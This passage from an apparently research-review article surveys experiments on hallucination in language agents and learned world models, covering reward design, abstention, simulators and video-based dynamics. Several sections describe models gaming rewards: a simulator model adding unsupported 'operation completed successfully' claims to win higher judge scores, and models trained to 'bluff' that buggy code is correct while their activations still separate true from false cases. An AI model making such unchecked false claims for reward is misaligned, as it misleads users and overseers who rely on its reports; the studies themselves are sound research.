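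Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, come closer to separating them. They started with agents trained by reinforcement learning, which attempt tasks and receive a reward for success. The record of each attempt contains the agent's actions and their results, but the usual loss covers only the actions. Lu and colleagues added a loss for predicting the results. Because the results were already in the record, this needed no further interaction with the environment, and it lengthened each training step by about 2%.

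The table gives the success rates of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In two of the control experiments, the researchers corrupted the results the model had to predict.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward only | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| Reward and prediction of results | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| The same, with results shuffled among actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| The same, with random tokens as results | 69.8% | 60.8% |
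| The same, with cross-entropy on the results | 68.5% | 57.2% |

Most of the gain disappeared when the results no longer matched the actions, so the model benefited from learning what its actions do, not just from having more tokens to predict. This is good evidence that the loss matters when the amount of experience stays the same. The content of that experience can still change, because an agent that improves early in training reaches different pages later.

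A Llama model with three billion parameters gained far more, going from 4.0% to 62.2% on WebShop. With rewards alone, it had almost never succeeded, so it had almost nothing to learn from until it was also trained to predict results. In such a case, the added loss mainly makes up for a lack of rewards, which is a different problem from having learned the wrong objective.

The last row of the table is awkward for any simple lesson about predicting states. With ordinary cross-entropy on the results, the agent did worse than with rewards alone. Lu and colleagues blame the noise in what environments return, such as product names, identification numbers and random strings. Their own loss for a token is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to it, and it ignores tokens whose probability is already above 0.2. How strongly each loss pushes the model to raise the token's score is

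cross-entropy: 1 − p
Lu and colleagues' loss: p(1 − p)

For a token with a probability of 0.01, the first is 0.99 and the second about 0.01. Cross-entropy therefore has the strongest effect on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Many of these tokens state arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be derived from the environment's rules.

Cross-entropy has worked in other experiments. Zhang and colleagues used it to train a model to predict results in a separate stage, then finished with imitation. ECHO added cross-entropy on a computer terminal's output during reinforcement learning and roughly doubled the agent's score on a test of terminal tasks. Terminal output may be easier to predict than a list of products, though nobody has shown that this explains the difference in results.

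Lu and colleagues also tested agents that answer factual questions using a search engine. A wrong answer in these tests is a false claim, but the scores don't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. The average gain over seven benchmarks was between 0.9 and 3.0 points, depending on the model and the learning algorithm. These gains were smaller than most of those in the household and shopping tasks, as one would expect if learning what actions do helps little with fixed facts.

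All these agents still learn by predicting tokens, and the text that an environment returns is an observation, not the latent state. For example, a shop's web page may list an item as available when the warehouse has just run out. The experiments therefore support training agents to predict the effects of their actions, which ordinary imitation and reward-based training neglect. They don't support the stronger claim that predicting text is itself the problem, because the agents improved by learning to predict more text of a particular kind.

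### Counting invented states

Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, propose a measure that would test the objective account more directly. Their hallucinated-state rate is the share of an agent's predictions about the state of its environment that turn out to be false. For example, an agent makes an error if it tries to open a door and assumes that it worked, but the door is still closed. Even rare errors add up over a long task. If each step had an independent 5% chance of an error, the chance of at least one in 20 steps would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

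Song and Cai left the language model's training unchanged but paired it with a small separate model that had learned from the environment's true transitions and could challenge the agent's predictions. This raised the task completion rate from 66.8% to 83.8%. For these large-scale tests, however, they replaced the language model with a program that imitated GPT-4o-mini's choices and mistakes, so the result is only indirect evidence about real agents.

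The most informative counts from a real language model come from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to simulate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines and phones. The first two stages of training used the next-token loss. In the third, another language model compared each simulated response with the real one and scored it for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, while programs checked some responses. This stage changed the objective because it scored a whole response against what had really happened.

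On a 100-point test, the full training raised the smaller model's average from 47.7 to 56.4 and the larger one's from 54.7 to 58.7. During the third stage, factuality had the largest relative improvement of any quality, 11.3%, but still scored lowest. The search engine was the hardest environment, and no model scored above 37.8 on it. A model can work out that a command will fail because a program is missing, but not what is on a web page it has never seen. The coverage account explains this better than the objective account.

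Covering more facts accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave a model only terminal data in the third stage, its score for simulating search engines also rose, from 20.2 to 32.0. The new objective also led the model to add unsupported claims such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which earned higher marks without making the simulation more accurate. The researchers' measures against this included the automatic checks.

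Zuo and colleagues then used a model trained to predict environments as an agent, with no further training. It scored higher on all seven agent benchmarks than it had before it was trained to predict environments. On terminal tasks, its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. On a benchmark for calling software tools, its hallucination score rose from 82.3 to 84.4, and its score for tasks with several turns rose from 47.3 to 60.4. Each figure comes from a single run, so the two-point difference in the hallucination score could be chance. The experiment also doesn't show whether an equal amount of training on some other reasoning task would have helped as much.

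They also examined the agent's written reasoning on terminal tasks. In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejected the list's address. Before the extra training, the agent wrongly predicted that the server would choose a delivery route before checking whether the recipient existed, and it kept changing the routing settings until time ran out. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient first, added the address to the list of known recipients and completed the task.

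Training on states reduced the share of false predictions from 30.1% to 21.7% across all steps where the model explicitly predicted what the terminal would do next. These predictions are claims about an environment, and they were checked against what the environment did. But the model decides when to write down a prediction. If the training also made it predict more often in easy cases and less often in hard ones, the share of false predictions would fall even if its knowledge of terminals had not improved.

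## Experiments that reward models for checked results

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own answers instead of existing text. A program checks the answers and marks misconceptions wrong, however popular they are. If models hallucinated simply because they learned to predict text, this training should make them hallucinate less.

Most of the experiments use an algorithm called GRPO. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers from the model and scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one. The standard version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

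### When guessing pays

Suppose a model has a probability q of answering a question correctly. If the grading program gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the model scores q on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. Even a guess at an unrecorded birthday scores 1/365 on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under any mixture of such graders, because at least one answer has some chance of being accepted.

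A penalty of λ for wrong answers changes the calculation. Answering now earns, on average,

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

Abstaining still earns 0, so answering pays only when

q > λ/(1 + λ)

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

Nothing in this calculation depends on text, so a model trained to predict states should also guess if it is scored in this way.

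### Evidence of an increase

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition math problems. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but every problem had an answer, so this reply never earned a reward. After training, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. Across the four models and three sets of unanswerable questions, all but one of the refusal rates after training were below 10%.

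In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the model has to find the erased number. Shi and colleagues removed the condition that the integers start at 1, so the problem has no unique answer. A model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues blame rewards that do nothing to discourage confident answers. To test this, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded models for refusing to answer them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems instead of 8%. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on competition problems. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data.

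The same model's refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, rose from 9% to 99%. Shi and colleagues conclude that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But they did not test it on factual questions that have answers, so it may have learned to refuse factual questions whether or not they have answers. Their reward also favours some guessing. If u is the probability that a problem is unanswerable and q is the model's chance of solving it if an answer exists, the expected reward is u for refusing and (1 − u)q for answering. At u = 10%, answering has the higher expected reward whenever q is above about 11%.

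*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025), also known as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, compared existing models with and without training in long reasoning. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct answers for three pairs of models on three benchmarks.

| Models compared | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
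| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

The largest declines are in distilled models, which learned by imitating R1's written reasoning rather than from rewards. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three benchmarks. The HaluEval scores are also odd, because the task is to choose which of two answers is correct, and random guessing would score about 50%. A score of 11.6% suggests a cause other than ignorance, perhaps answers in a format the scoring program could not read.

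*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) included distilled models as a control. On a set of factual questions, the ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model left 2,492 unattempted, the distilled version left 76, and a version trained by reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions that all three attempted, their accuracy was between 17.1% and 17.5%. Imitating long reasoning was therefore enough to remove most of the abstentions, without any reward for results.

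DeepSeek-R1 also left fewer questions unattempted than V3 (81 against 480). On the questions both attempted, it was more accurate (34.6% against 27.5%) and better calibrated. Tu and colleagues describe its accuracy on the newly attempted questions as modest. A model can thus be more accurate than its predecessor on the questions both attempt and still make more false claims, because it answers questions its predecessor would have left unanswered.

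Li and Ng offer a different explanation, based on how training with a 1-or-0 reward proceeds. Only a model's correct answers produce any training signal. If 1% of its answers are correct, the random variation in the signal is about ten times its average. To find the rare right answers, the model has to keep its answers varied, which produces more false ones. And if it puts all its probability on a wrong answer, it never produces the right one, so training never corrects it. The noisy signal and the misplaced probability explain why training may fail to remove an error, but not why a model would start to answer questions it used to decline. The expected reward from guessing explains that more directly.

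### Paying for "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same models on the same questions with two rewards. The two-way reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The three-way reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer. The table gives average percentages over four factual benchmarks for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, answering both from memory and with retrieved documents.

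| Setting and reward | Correct | False | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From memory, before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| From memory, two-way reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| From memory, three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| With documents, before training | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| With documents, two-way reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| With documents, three-way reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

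The two-way reward eliminated abstention in both settings. When the model answered from memory, most of its former abstentions became false answers, which increased hallucination. With documents, it learned to find more of the answers and made fewer false claims, even though it guessed more.

Since the two rewards shared the same questions, model and algorithm, this is strong evidence that the training objective affects how often a model hallucinates. The three-way reward made the model better at choosing when to answer, but didn't give it more knowledge. With documents, the model gave fewer correct answers than under the two-way reward, although 70% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 52%. Abstaining at random would have left that share unchanged.

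Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. On one benchmark, raising it from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5 increased abstentions from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7% and reduced false answers from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. These trends are expected, since the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining rises from 25% to 50% to 75%.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why the exact thresholds are less reliable. Suppose six of the eight answers in a group are abstentions and two are false. After standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, each abstention has an advantage of 0.58 and each false answer has −1.73, whether the penalty for a false answer is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain correct answers, false answers and abstentions, and such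 groups are rare.

He and colleagues removed the division and put the required confidence, c, in the prompt. The penalty for a false answer is then c/(1 − c), which makes c the threshold for answering. They also scaled down the rewards for high values of c as training went on, so that a few huge penalties would not dominate. As the required confidence rose from 10% to 90%, a four-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to abstaining on 49%. Its accuracy when it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to follow the instruction, although 81% is short of the 90% requested. Its correct answers fell from roughly 55% of all questions to 41%, and its false answers fell from 26% to 10%.

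Other groups adjust the reward to the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. For abstaining, it gives 1 minus the model's estimated success rate, before an adjustment for the state of training. Without that adjustment, answering has the higher expected reward when the success rate is above one half. *CalibraRL* (2026) also bases the reward for abstaining on the model's other attempts at the same question. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model state its confidence and add a Brier score to the reward, which penalises the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10%. They report that training with right-or-wrong rewards alone worsens calibration and can increase false answers in other subjects.

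### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Rewarding only the final answer leaves the reasoning before it unchecked. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 puzzle tasks. They cut its written reasoning short at different points and measured how much this changed the probability of its answer. This effect weakened during training in 19 tasks. By the end, it was close to zero in 18 tasks, so the answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning began. In 17 tasks, it also became harder for a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Accuracy still often rose. Such reasoning may therefore contain claims that no program checked and that the answer doesn't depend on.

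To reduce hallucination, Li and Ng compare every sentence of a model's reasoning with passages from Wikipedia. Training encourages sentences that follow from the passages and discourages those that contradict them, even if the final answer is right. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and accuracy on school mathematics rose from 65.2% to 89.5%.

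These methods did not always reduce hallucination when other researchers tested them. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards on questions that require facts from more than one document. They made some questions unanswerable by removing a necessary document and counted "I don't know" as the correct answer to those. Li and Ng's method reduced a Llama model's average hallucination rate from 30.4% to 11.8% but raised a Qwen model's from 16.2% to 18.3%. The method of Damani and colleagues increased hallucination in both models.

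Plain GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, reduced the Llama model's rate from 30.4% to 16.1%. Unlike in Shi and colleagues' experiment, the correct response to some training questions was "I don't know", so the reward depended on whether the model was right to abstain.

Gui and colleagues combine a penalty for false answers with a check by another model on whether each reasoning step relies only on the necessary evidence. If a response scores above its group's average, training reinforces only the supported steps, and if it scores below, training penalises only the unsupported ones. With both the penalty and the check, the Llama model's hallucination rate fell to 9.8%, compared with 13.1% for the three-way reward. Its share of correct responses, including proper refusals, rose from 62.3% before training to 84.3%.

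For the Qwen model, adding the penalty to plain GRPO cut the hallucination rate from 14.4% to 8.8%, while adding the checks cut it only to 12.0%. Either addition alone reduced correct responses by at least three points, but the two together left them almost unchanged and cut hallucination to 7.3%. The share of reasoning steps supported by the evidence rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, but it barely changed with rewards for outcomes alone. The method needs a dataset that lists the necessary evidence for every question, and few subjects have one.

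Even where a program can check every answer, the errors that remain may be harder for people to notice. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. People easily notice the error when a model says a cloudy sky is clear, but often miss it when a model says a boat is wooden and the picture doesn't show the material. A reward for accuracy removed 53% of one model's errors on questions where mistakes are easy to notice, but only 23% on questions where they are hard to notice. When the researchers increased the penalty for errors that people tend to miss, the reduction on the hard-to-notice questions rose to 36%.

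### When an unchecked claim pays

Some claims are much easier to check than their opposites. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give the example of a model judging whether a Python function is correct. If the model answers "buggy" and supplies an input on which the function fails, a program can confirm the failure, but no set of tests can prove the answer "correct". Training that rewards "correct" whenever the tests find no bug will also reward it when they have missed one. They call the answer "correct" on a buggy program a bluff. Their experiments reward "correct" without running any tests, so every buggy program represents one whose bug the tests would miss.

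Let b be the payment for the unchecked verdict, r the payment for a confirmed counterexample and p the probability that the model's counterexample works. On a buggy program, a bluff always earns b, while an honest attempt earns pr on average. If k of the n answers in a group are bluffs, their expected advantages under GRPO without the division are

bluff: (n − k)/n · (b − pr)
honest attempt: k/n · (pr − b)

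Training therefore favours honesty when pr/b is greater than 1. One of their coding models had p = 0.735. If the reward for either verdict were 1, bluffing would earn 1 and honesty 0.735. The reward for a confirmed counterexample would have to exceed 1.36 for honesty to be the better strategy.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold in seven conditions. Four used logic puzzles in which the model must say whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, two used Python functions, and one used school mathematics. They counted a model as collapsed if it gave the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible. No model that started with pr/b above 1 ended up collapsed.

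Just below the threshold, the result could go either way, because p changes during training. Bluffs replace honest attempts, but the remaining attempts improve because only those that work earn a reward. If pr/b passes 1 before the attempts disappear, honesty recovers. At a starting ratio of 0.95 on the easier puzzles, honesty fell in all four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. At 0.93, it recovered in one of two runs. A control lottery rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. Honesty collapsed in all nine lottery runs that started below the threshold, but recovered in five of the nine matching runs with a real checker. Those five therefore recovered because the reward depended on whether the attempt worked.

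Training on correct programs also teaches the model to answer "correct", and this tendency carries over to buggy programs. A training step therefore increases honesty only when pr/b > 1 + κ, where κ is the strength of the tendency and p is weighted towards the programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. The tendency weakens as the model settles on the right answer for correct programs, so runs with pr/b just above 1 become less honest at first and then recover.

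If the reward for honesty is too large, the model starts to call correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted this would happen above a ratio of about 2.2. Two coding models recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs at a ratio of 2, about as many as before training, but only 45% and 52% at a ratio of 3.

In the mathematics condition, the model receives the reward for "I don't know" without any check, so it may learn to say this about problems it could solve. It was right on about 70% of the training problems, so answering every problem scores worse than answering none once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, the model stopped answering almost entirely. The penalty did not train it to follow the best strategy, which was still to answer any problem on which it was more than 90% likely to be right.

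To test whether collapsed models still represented which cases were true, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to the activations of the easier-puzzle model before reinforcement learning. They applied the unchanged probe to ten collapsed versions of that model. It still scored a random true case higher than a random false one between 92% and 99% of the time. But the scores of the false cases had shifted, so the probe classified most of them as true at its original cutoff, as the collapsed models did. The models' activations still separated true cases from false ones, although their answers no longer did. A faulty representation of the puzzle therefore can't explain the false claims, which came from a reward that encouraged them.

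Results from a different reward on the same puzzles support this. When the researchers rewarded any verdict that came with a valid proof, and nothing else, the models stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest throughout training. Learning from results made the models more truthful when their claims were checked, and less truthful when they were rewarded for claims that could not be checked. This supports the broad view that the objective matters, but not the narrower view that predicting text is what makes models hallucinate. The evidence comes from small models and from tasks where someone already knows the right answer. Bottman and Oblomkov used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and ran many of their conditions only once. There is usually no proof of correctness to reward for a Python function, or for much of what people ask chatbots.

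## Models compared with a simulator

A simulator is a program that holds the complete state of a small world and computes how each action changes it. Researchers can use it to check any claim about that world, including predictions, so they can count a model's errors without human judges. They have done this for language models and for systems that learn dynamics from video.

### FLUX

FLUX, the number game that Alaswad and colleagues invented, starts with a row of five numbers: 2, 1, 3, 1, 2. On each turn, a player picks one number and either doubles it or halves it, rounding down. A number that reaches zero disappears. The two players have different goals:

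- The Shrinker wins at once if only one number is left.
- The Amplifier wins at once if the numbers add up to more than 20.
- At move 15, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers remain. Otherwise the Amplifier wins.

Suppose the row is 2, 6, 2 and it is the Amplifier's turn. Doubling the 6 gives 2, 12, 2, with a sum of 16. The Amplifier now threatens to double the 12, which would bring the sum to 28. The Shrinker's only good reply is to halve the 12, which restores 2, 6, 2. The players can repeat this until move 15, when three numbers remain and the Amplifier wins. The Amplifier can force a win from the opening row in much the same way.

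The trained agent learned by Q-learning. It kept a table with a score for each move in each position it had met, and updated the scores as it played:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.2 · [r + 0.92 · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the position, a the move, r the reward and s′ the next position. After 30,000 practice games, the agent's tables covered 3,092 positions for the Shrinker and 2,657 for the Amplifier. The simulator supplies s′, so the formula doesn't train the agent to predict it. Alaswad and colleagues call this a world-model agent, but it learned which moves lead to reward under rules that were already in the code. The experiment therefore doesn't compare learning to predict text with learning to predict states.

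GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024 or early 2025, each played the agent 100 times in each role. The agent won 79% of the games, the models won 11%, and 9.7% were listed as invalid moves. It is unclear why invalid moves are a separate outcome, since according to the paper a random legal move replaced each invalid one, which should have let the game continue.

The paper also reports results for a player that picks legal moves at random, which gives a baseline for the low win rate. As the Shrinker, the random player beat the trained agent in 1.2% of games, while the language models averaged 9.3%. As the Amplifier, it won 10.5% and the language models averaged 13.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The language models were therefore clearly better than random only as the Shrinker, even though the Amplifier has the winning side.

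A hand-written Amplifier that looked only one move ahead, with no practice and no access to the simulator, beat the trained Shrinker in all 1,000 of their games. In the reverse match, the trained Amplifier always beat a hand-written Shrinker, which Alaswad and colleagues cite as evidence that planning over states works better than looking one move ahead. But the Amplifier won both matches, which suggests that a player's role mattered more than its method.

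They also describe the language models' mistakes as failures to keep track of the state. For example, some models picked cells that had already disappeared. But the prompt showed the current row at every turn, so the models didn't have to remember it. They may have misread the row or confused it with one from earlier in the conversation. Picking a cell that has disappeared at least implies a false claim about the board, unlike a legal but foolish move.

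The game is also deliberately simple and fully visible, as Alaswad and colleagues acknowledge. A fairer comparison would give a language model the same 30,000 games to learn from, or let it run the simulator before each move.

### Seeing and simulating

*HalluWorld* counts false answers instead of wins. Its questions concern three kinds of world:

- **Grids.** Small rooms contain keys, doors, fire, rising water and notice boards, some of which give false information. There are 839 questions about 33 levels.
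- **Chess.** The researchers took positions from online puzzles and added 14 random legal moves, so that a model could not rely on familiar games. They asked seven kinds of question, each about 50 positions.
- **Terminals.** An AI agent attempted 110 software tasks by typing commands. The 529 questions concern the resulting logs, which are mostly between 30,000 and 60,000 characters long.

The questions fall into five types. Perceptual questions ask what the current observation shows, while memory questions require earlier observations. Causal questions ask why something happened or what an action would do. Uncertainty questions test whether a model recognises that the evidence is insufficient, and compound questions combine several skills. Chess has no uncertainty questions because the state is always fully determined.

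The table gives the share of false answers in the grids. GPT-5.5 used extended thinking, so it wrote out its reasoning before answering. The other three models answered directly.

| Model | Perceptual | Memory | Causal | Uncertainty | Compound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 5.9% | 25.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 20.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 17.2% | 29.0% | 0.5% | 11.3% |
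| GPT-4o-mini | 34.9% | 39.0% | 30.9% | 5.1% | 28.7% |

GPT-4o-mini was about as bad at reading a room as at predicting what would happen in it. GPT-5.5 almost never misread a room, but its predictions were only slightly better than GPT-4o-mini's. In one hard level, the room floods by one row at each step, and the model has to work out which squares will still be passable later.

We would expect this pattern if the training objective were the cause, since text prediction trains a model on descriptions and never directly on transitions. But predictions also involve more steps, so small errors can add up whatever the training objective. The causal levels also used a different format, combining a text description, a map and earlier observations in one long prompt, while the perceptual levels used either a description or a map. In this study, format alone could greatly change the error rate.

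### Thinking for longer

Extended thinking did little to reduce errors on causal questions in the grids. GPT-5.5 was wrong 24.5% of the time without it and 24.7% with a high thinking budget. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 19.7% without thinking to 27.1% with the largest budget. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to invent intermediate states.

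Letting GPT-5.5 think before answering cut its overall error rate in chess from 48.3% to 0.3%. One task was to count captures over a sequence of 25 to 88 moves without seeing the board. GPT-5.5 failed 85.4% of these questions when it answered at once and none when it could think first. The same trained network gave both sets of answers, so it had evidently learned enough about chess to track a game but needed room to work through the moves. Models without thinking could write at most 256 tokens, while thinking models had up to 16,000 for their reasoning.

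Thinking also helped in the terminals, where GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 13.6% to 5.9%. About 24 of its 31 remaining errors were on uncertainty questions. It could find facts in a long log and work out what a command had done, but it still gave definite answers when the log didn't contain enough information. Training that rewards guessing explains these failures to abstain more naturally than a poor grasp of the terminal's dynamics does.

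### Could rarity explain the pattern?

The researchers say the grids have little overlap with pretraining data, whereas chess is well represented. The coverage account therefore predicts more errors in the grids than in chess. The table compares causal questions across the three worlds.

| Model | Grids | Chess | Terminals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, no thinking | 24.5% | 43.0% | 6.6% |
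| GPT-5.5, thinking | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no thinking | 19.7% | 49.0% | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking | 24.0% | 44.0% | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 25.2% | 48.0% | 10.4% |

GPT-5.5 with thinking fits the prediction almost perfectly, but the other rows do not. Without thinking, GPT-5.5 made more errors in chess than in the unfamiliar grids, and both Claude models were wrong about chess nearly half the time. The questions in the three worlds also differ in difficulty, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of rarity.

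Results within the grids are more informative. In one level, the model must work out whether a mechanism's effects last once it has been triggered. One version includes a notice board that gives the correct rule. GPT-5.5 was wrong 37.5% of the time with the notice and 36.3% without it, and Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 42.0% of the time with it and 28.4% without it. The notice should have helped if the models simply lacked the rule. In the flood room, Opus 4.6 made no errors, while OpenAI's o3 was wrong 43.3% of the time. The room is invented and presumably new to both models, so rarity alone cannot explain such a gap. Rarity could still matter indirectly if one model had seen more similar puzzles.

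Some models made fewer errors when they had access to the results of actions. In another version of the grid test, the questions were part of a conversation that recorded each move, chosen by a separate model, and the resulting observation. GPT-5.5's error rate was 27.4%, compared with 40.7% when it was given the same states without the record of moves. The error rate fell significantly for five of the 12 models and rose significantly for none. The models were not retrained, so some of the errors were due to the information they had when they answered.

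*HalluWorld* tested models only up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and some evidence suggests that stronger models would do better. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to forecast events in three simulated worlds, including rare events and the effects of interventions. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.86 with general measures of their capabilities. But a forecast is a probability, and a model can improve its forecasts without making fewer false claims when it has to give a single answer. The correlation also doesn't show which part of the models' training made the difference.

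### Systems that learn dynamics from video

The FLUX simulator makes no mistakes because its rules are written in code, but a system that learns the rules from experience can get them wrong. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang trained a learned system with 350 million parameters on recordings of simulated robots, walking figures and arcade games. The full collection has 427 hours of video covering 210 tasks. They trained on 200 and kept ten for later tests.

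An encoder turns each video frame into a code, a dynamics network predicts the next code from the recent codes and the chosen action, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. Hansen and Wang describe impossible events, such as the teleporting ball in Pong, and futures that ignore the action. To detect the latter, they shuffle the actions among recordings and check whether the predictions get worse. They also describe perceptual hallucination, in which the system misrepresents the scene before it predicts anything. For example, when shown an unfamiliar maze, it may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.

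They then mapped where the player or robot had been in the training data for four tasks. One sign of hallucination was strongest in places it had rarely visited, especially at the edges. To measure this sign, they decoded a predicted code into an image, encoded that image and checked how far the new code was from the original. The two codes are almost the same for a familiar scene, but usually not for an invented one. Across 9,000 test sequences, this measure and two others each had an absolute correlation of about 0.8 with the actual prediction error.

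Rarely visited places might be inherently harder to predict, so the experiments that changed the data are stronger evidence. The 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26% of the training frames, while the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. Hansen and Wang continued training with every task sampled equally often, and the accuracy of predicted videos rose by 0.88 decibels, or roughly 18% less squared error. When they balanced the data only for the encoder and decoder, and trained the dynamics network for equally long on the old mixture, the gain was 0.42 decibels, so about half of the improvement depended on balanced data for the dynamics network. Balancing that network's data also made the system much more sensitive to its actions.

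On the ten new tasks, the original system's predictions were far less accurate than repeating the last frame. Hansen and Wang then trained it further on 50 recordings per task, collected in different ways. The table compares the system's accuracy with that of repeating the last frame, and gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well a planner performed the tasks using the system's predictions. The first row shows the system after balanced training but before any training on the new tasks.

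| Source of the 50 recordings | Accuracy against repeating the last frame | Planning score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.28 |
| No actions taken | +0.7 dB | 0.16 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.23 |
| Actions chosen to expose hallucinations | +3.0 dB | 0.33 |
| Expert programs | +2.8 dB | 0.36 |
| Human players | +3.9 dB | 0.36 |

Most of the initial failure was perceptual. Retraining only the dynamics network on the random recordings left accuracy at −11.3 decibels, while retraining the encoder and decoder as well raised it to +2.7. The type of loss was the same in both cases, so these results are strong evidence for the coverage account, at least in simulated worlds.

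The measurements are less informative about how often the system makes false claims. Image accuracy falls when the background is blurry but may hardly change when a tiny ball is in the wrong place. Recordings without actions greatly improved the images but made planning worse, so the image and planning scores clearly measure different things. Hansen and Wang caution that their findings may not apply to much larger systems or to real robots.

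### Predicting features instead of pixels

*MEND* examines DINO-WM, which LeCun helped to develop. The system uses a fixed image encoder and predicts the encoded features of the next scene, so, as LeCun recommends, it doesn't have to fill in every pixel. The researchers tested it on two simple navigation tasks and used a decoder only to visualize the predictions.

The system still hallucinated. When it ran for 17 steps on its own predictions in a maze, the imagined agent ended up in a part of the maze that the real one never visited. The researchers distinguish states that no action could produce from possible states that could not have followed from the chosen action. In the long predictions, a fifth of the image patches accounted for more than 80% of the error. The rest of the scene was mostly right, which makes such mistakes easy to miss.

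To detect errors, a separate network trained on real transitions estimated how a predicted scene would have to change to become valid. It achieved an AUC of 0.80 on one task and 0.69 on the other. Moving predictions in the suggested direction reduced their error by only 6.4% and 3.0%, respectively. This kind of correction cannot fix a prediction that is possible but false, because nothing in the scene looks wrong. Similarly, someone checking a chatbot's answer cannot spot a plausible but invented birthday without a record of the real date.

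The study doesn't measure how often the system hallucinates, because for the detection tests the researchers labelled the half of its predictions with larger errors as incorrect, which fixes the rate at 50%. The study does show that replacing pixels with abstract features doesn't eliminate hallucination.

### Robots that grasp the air

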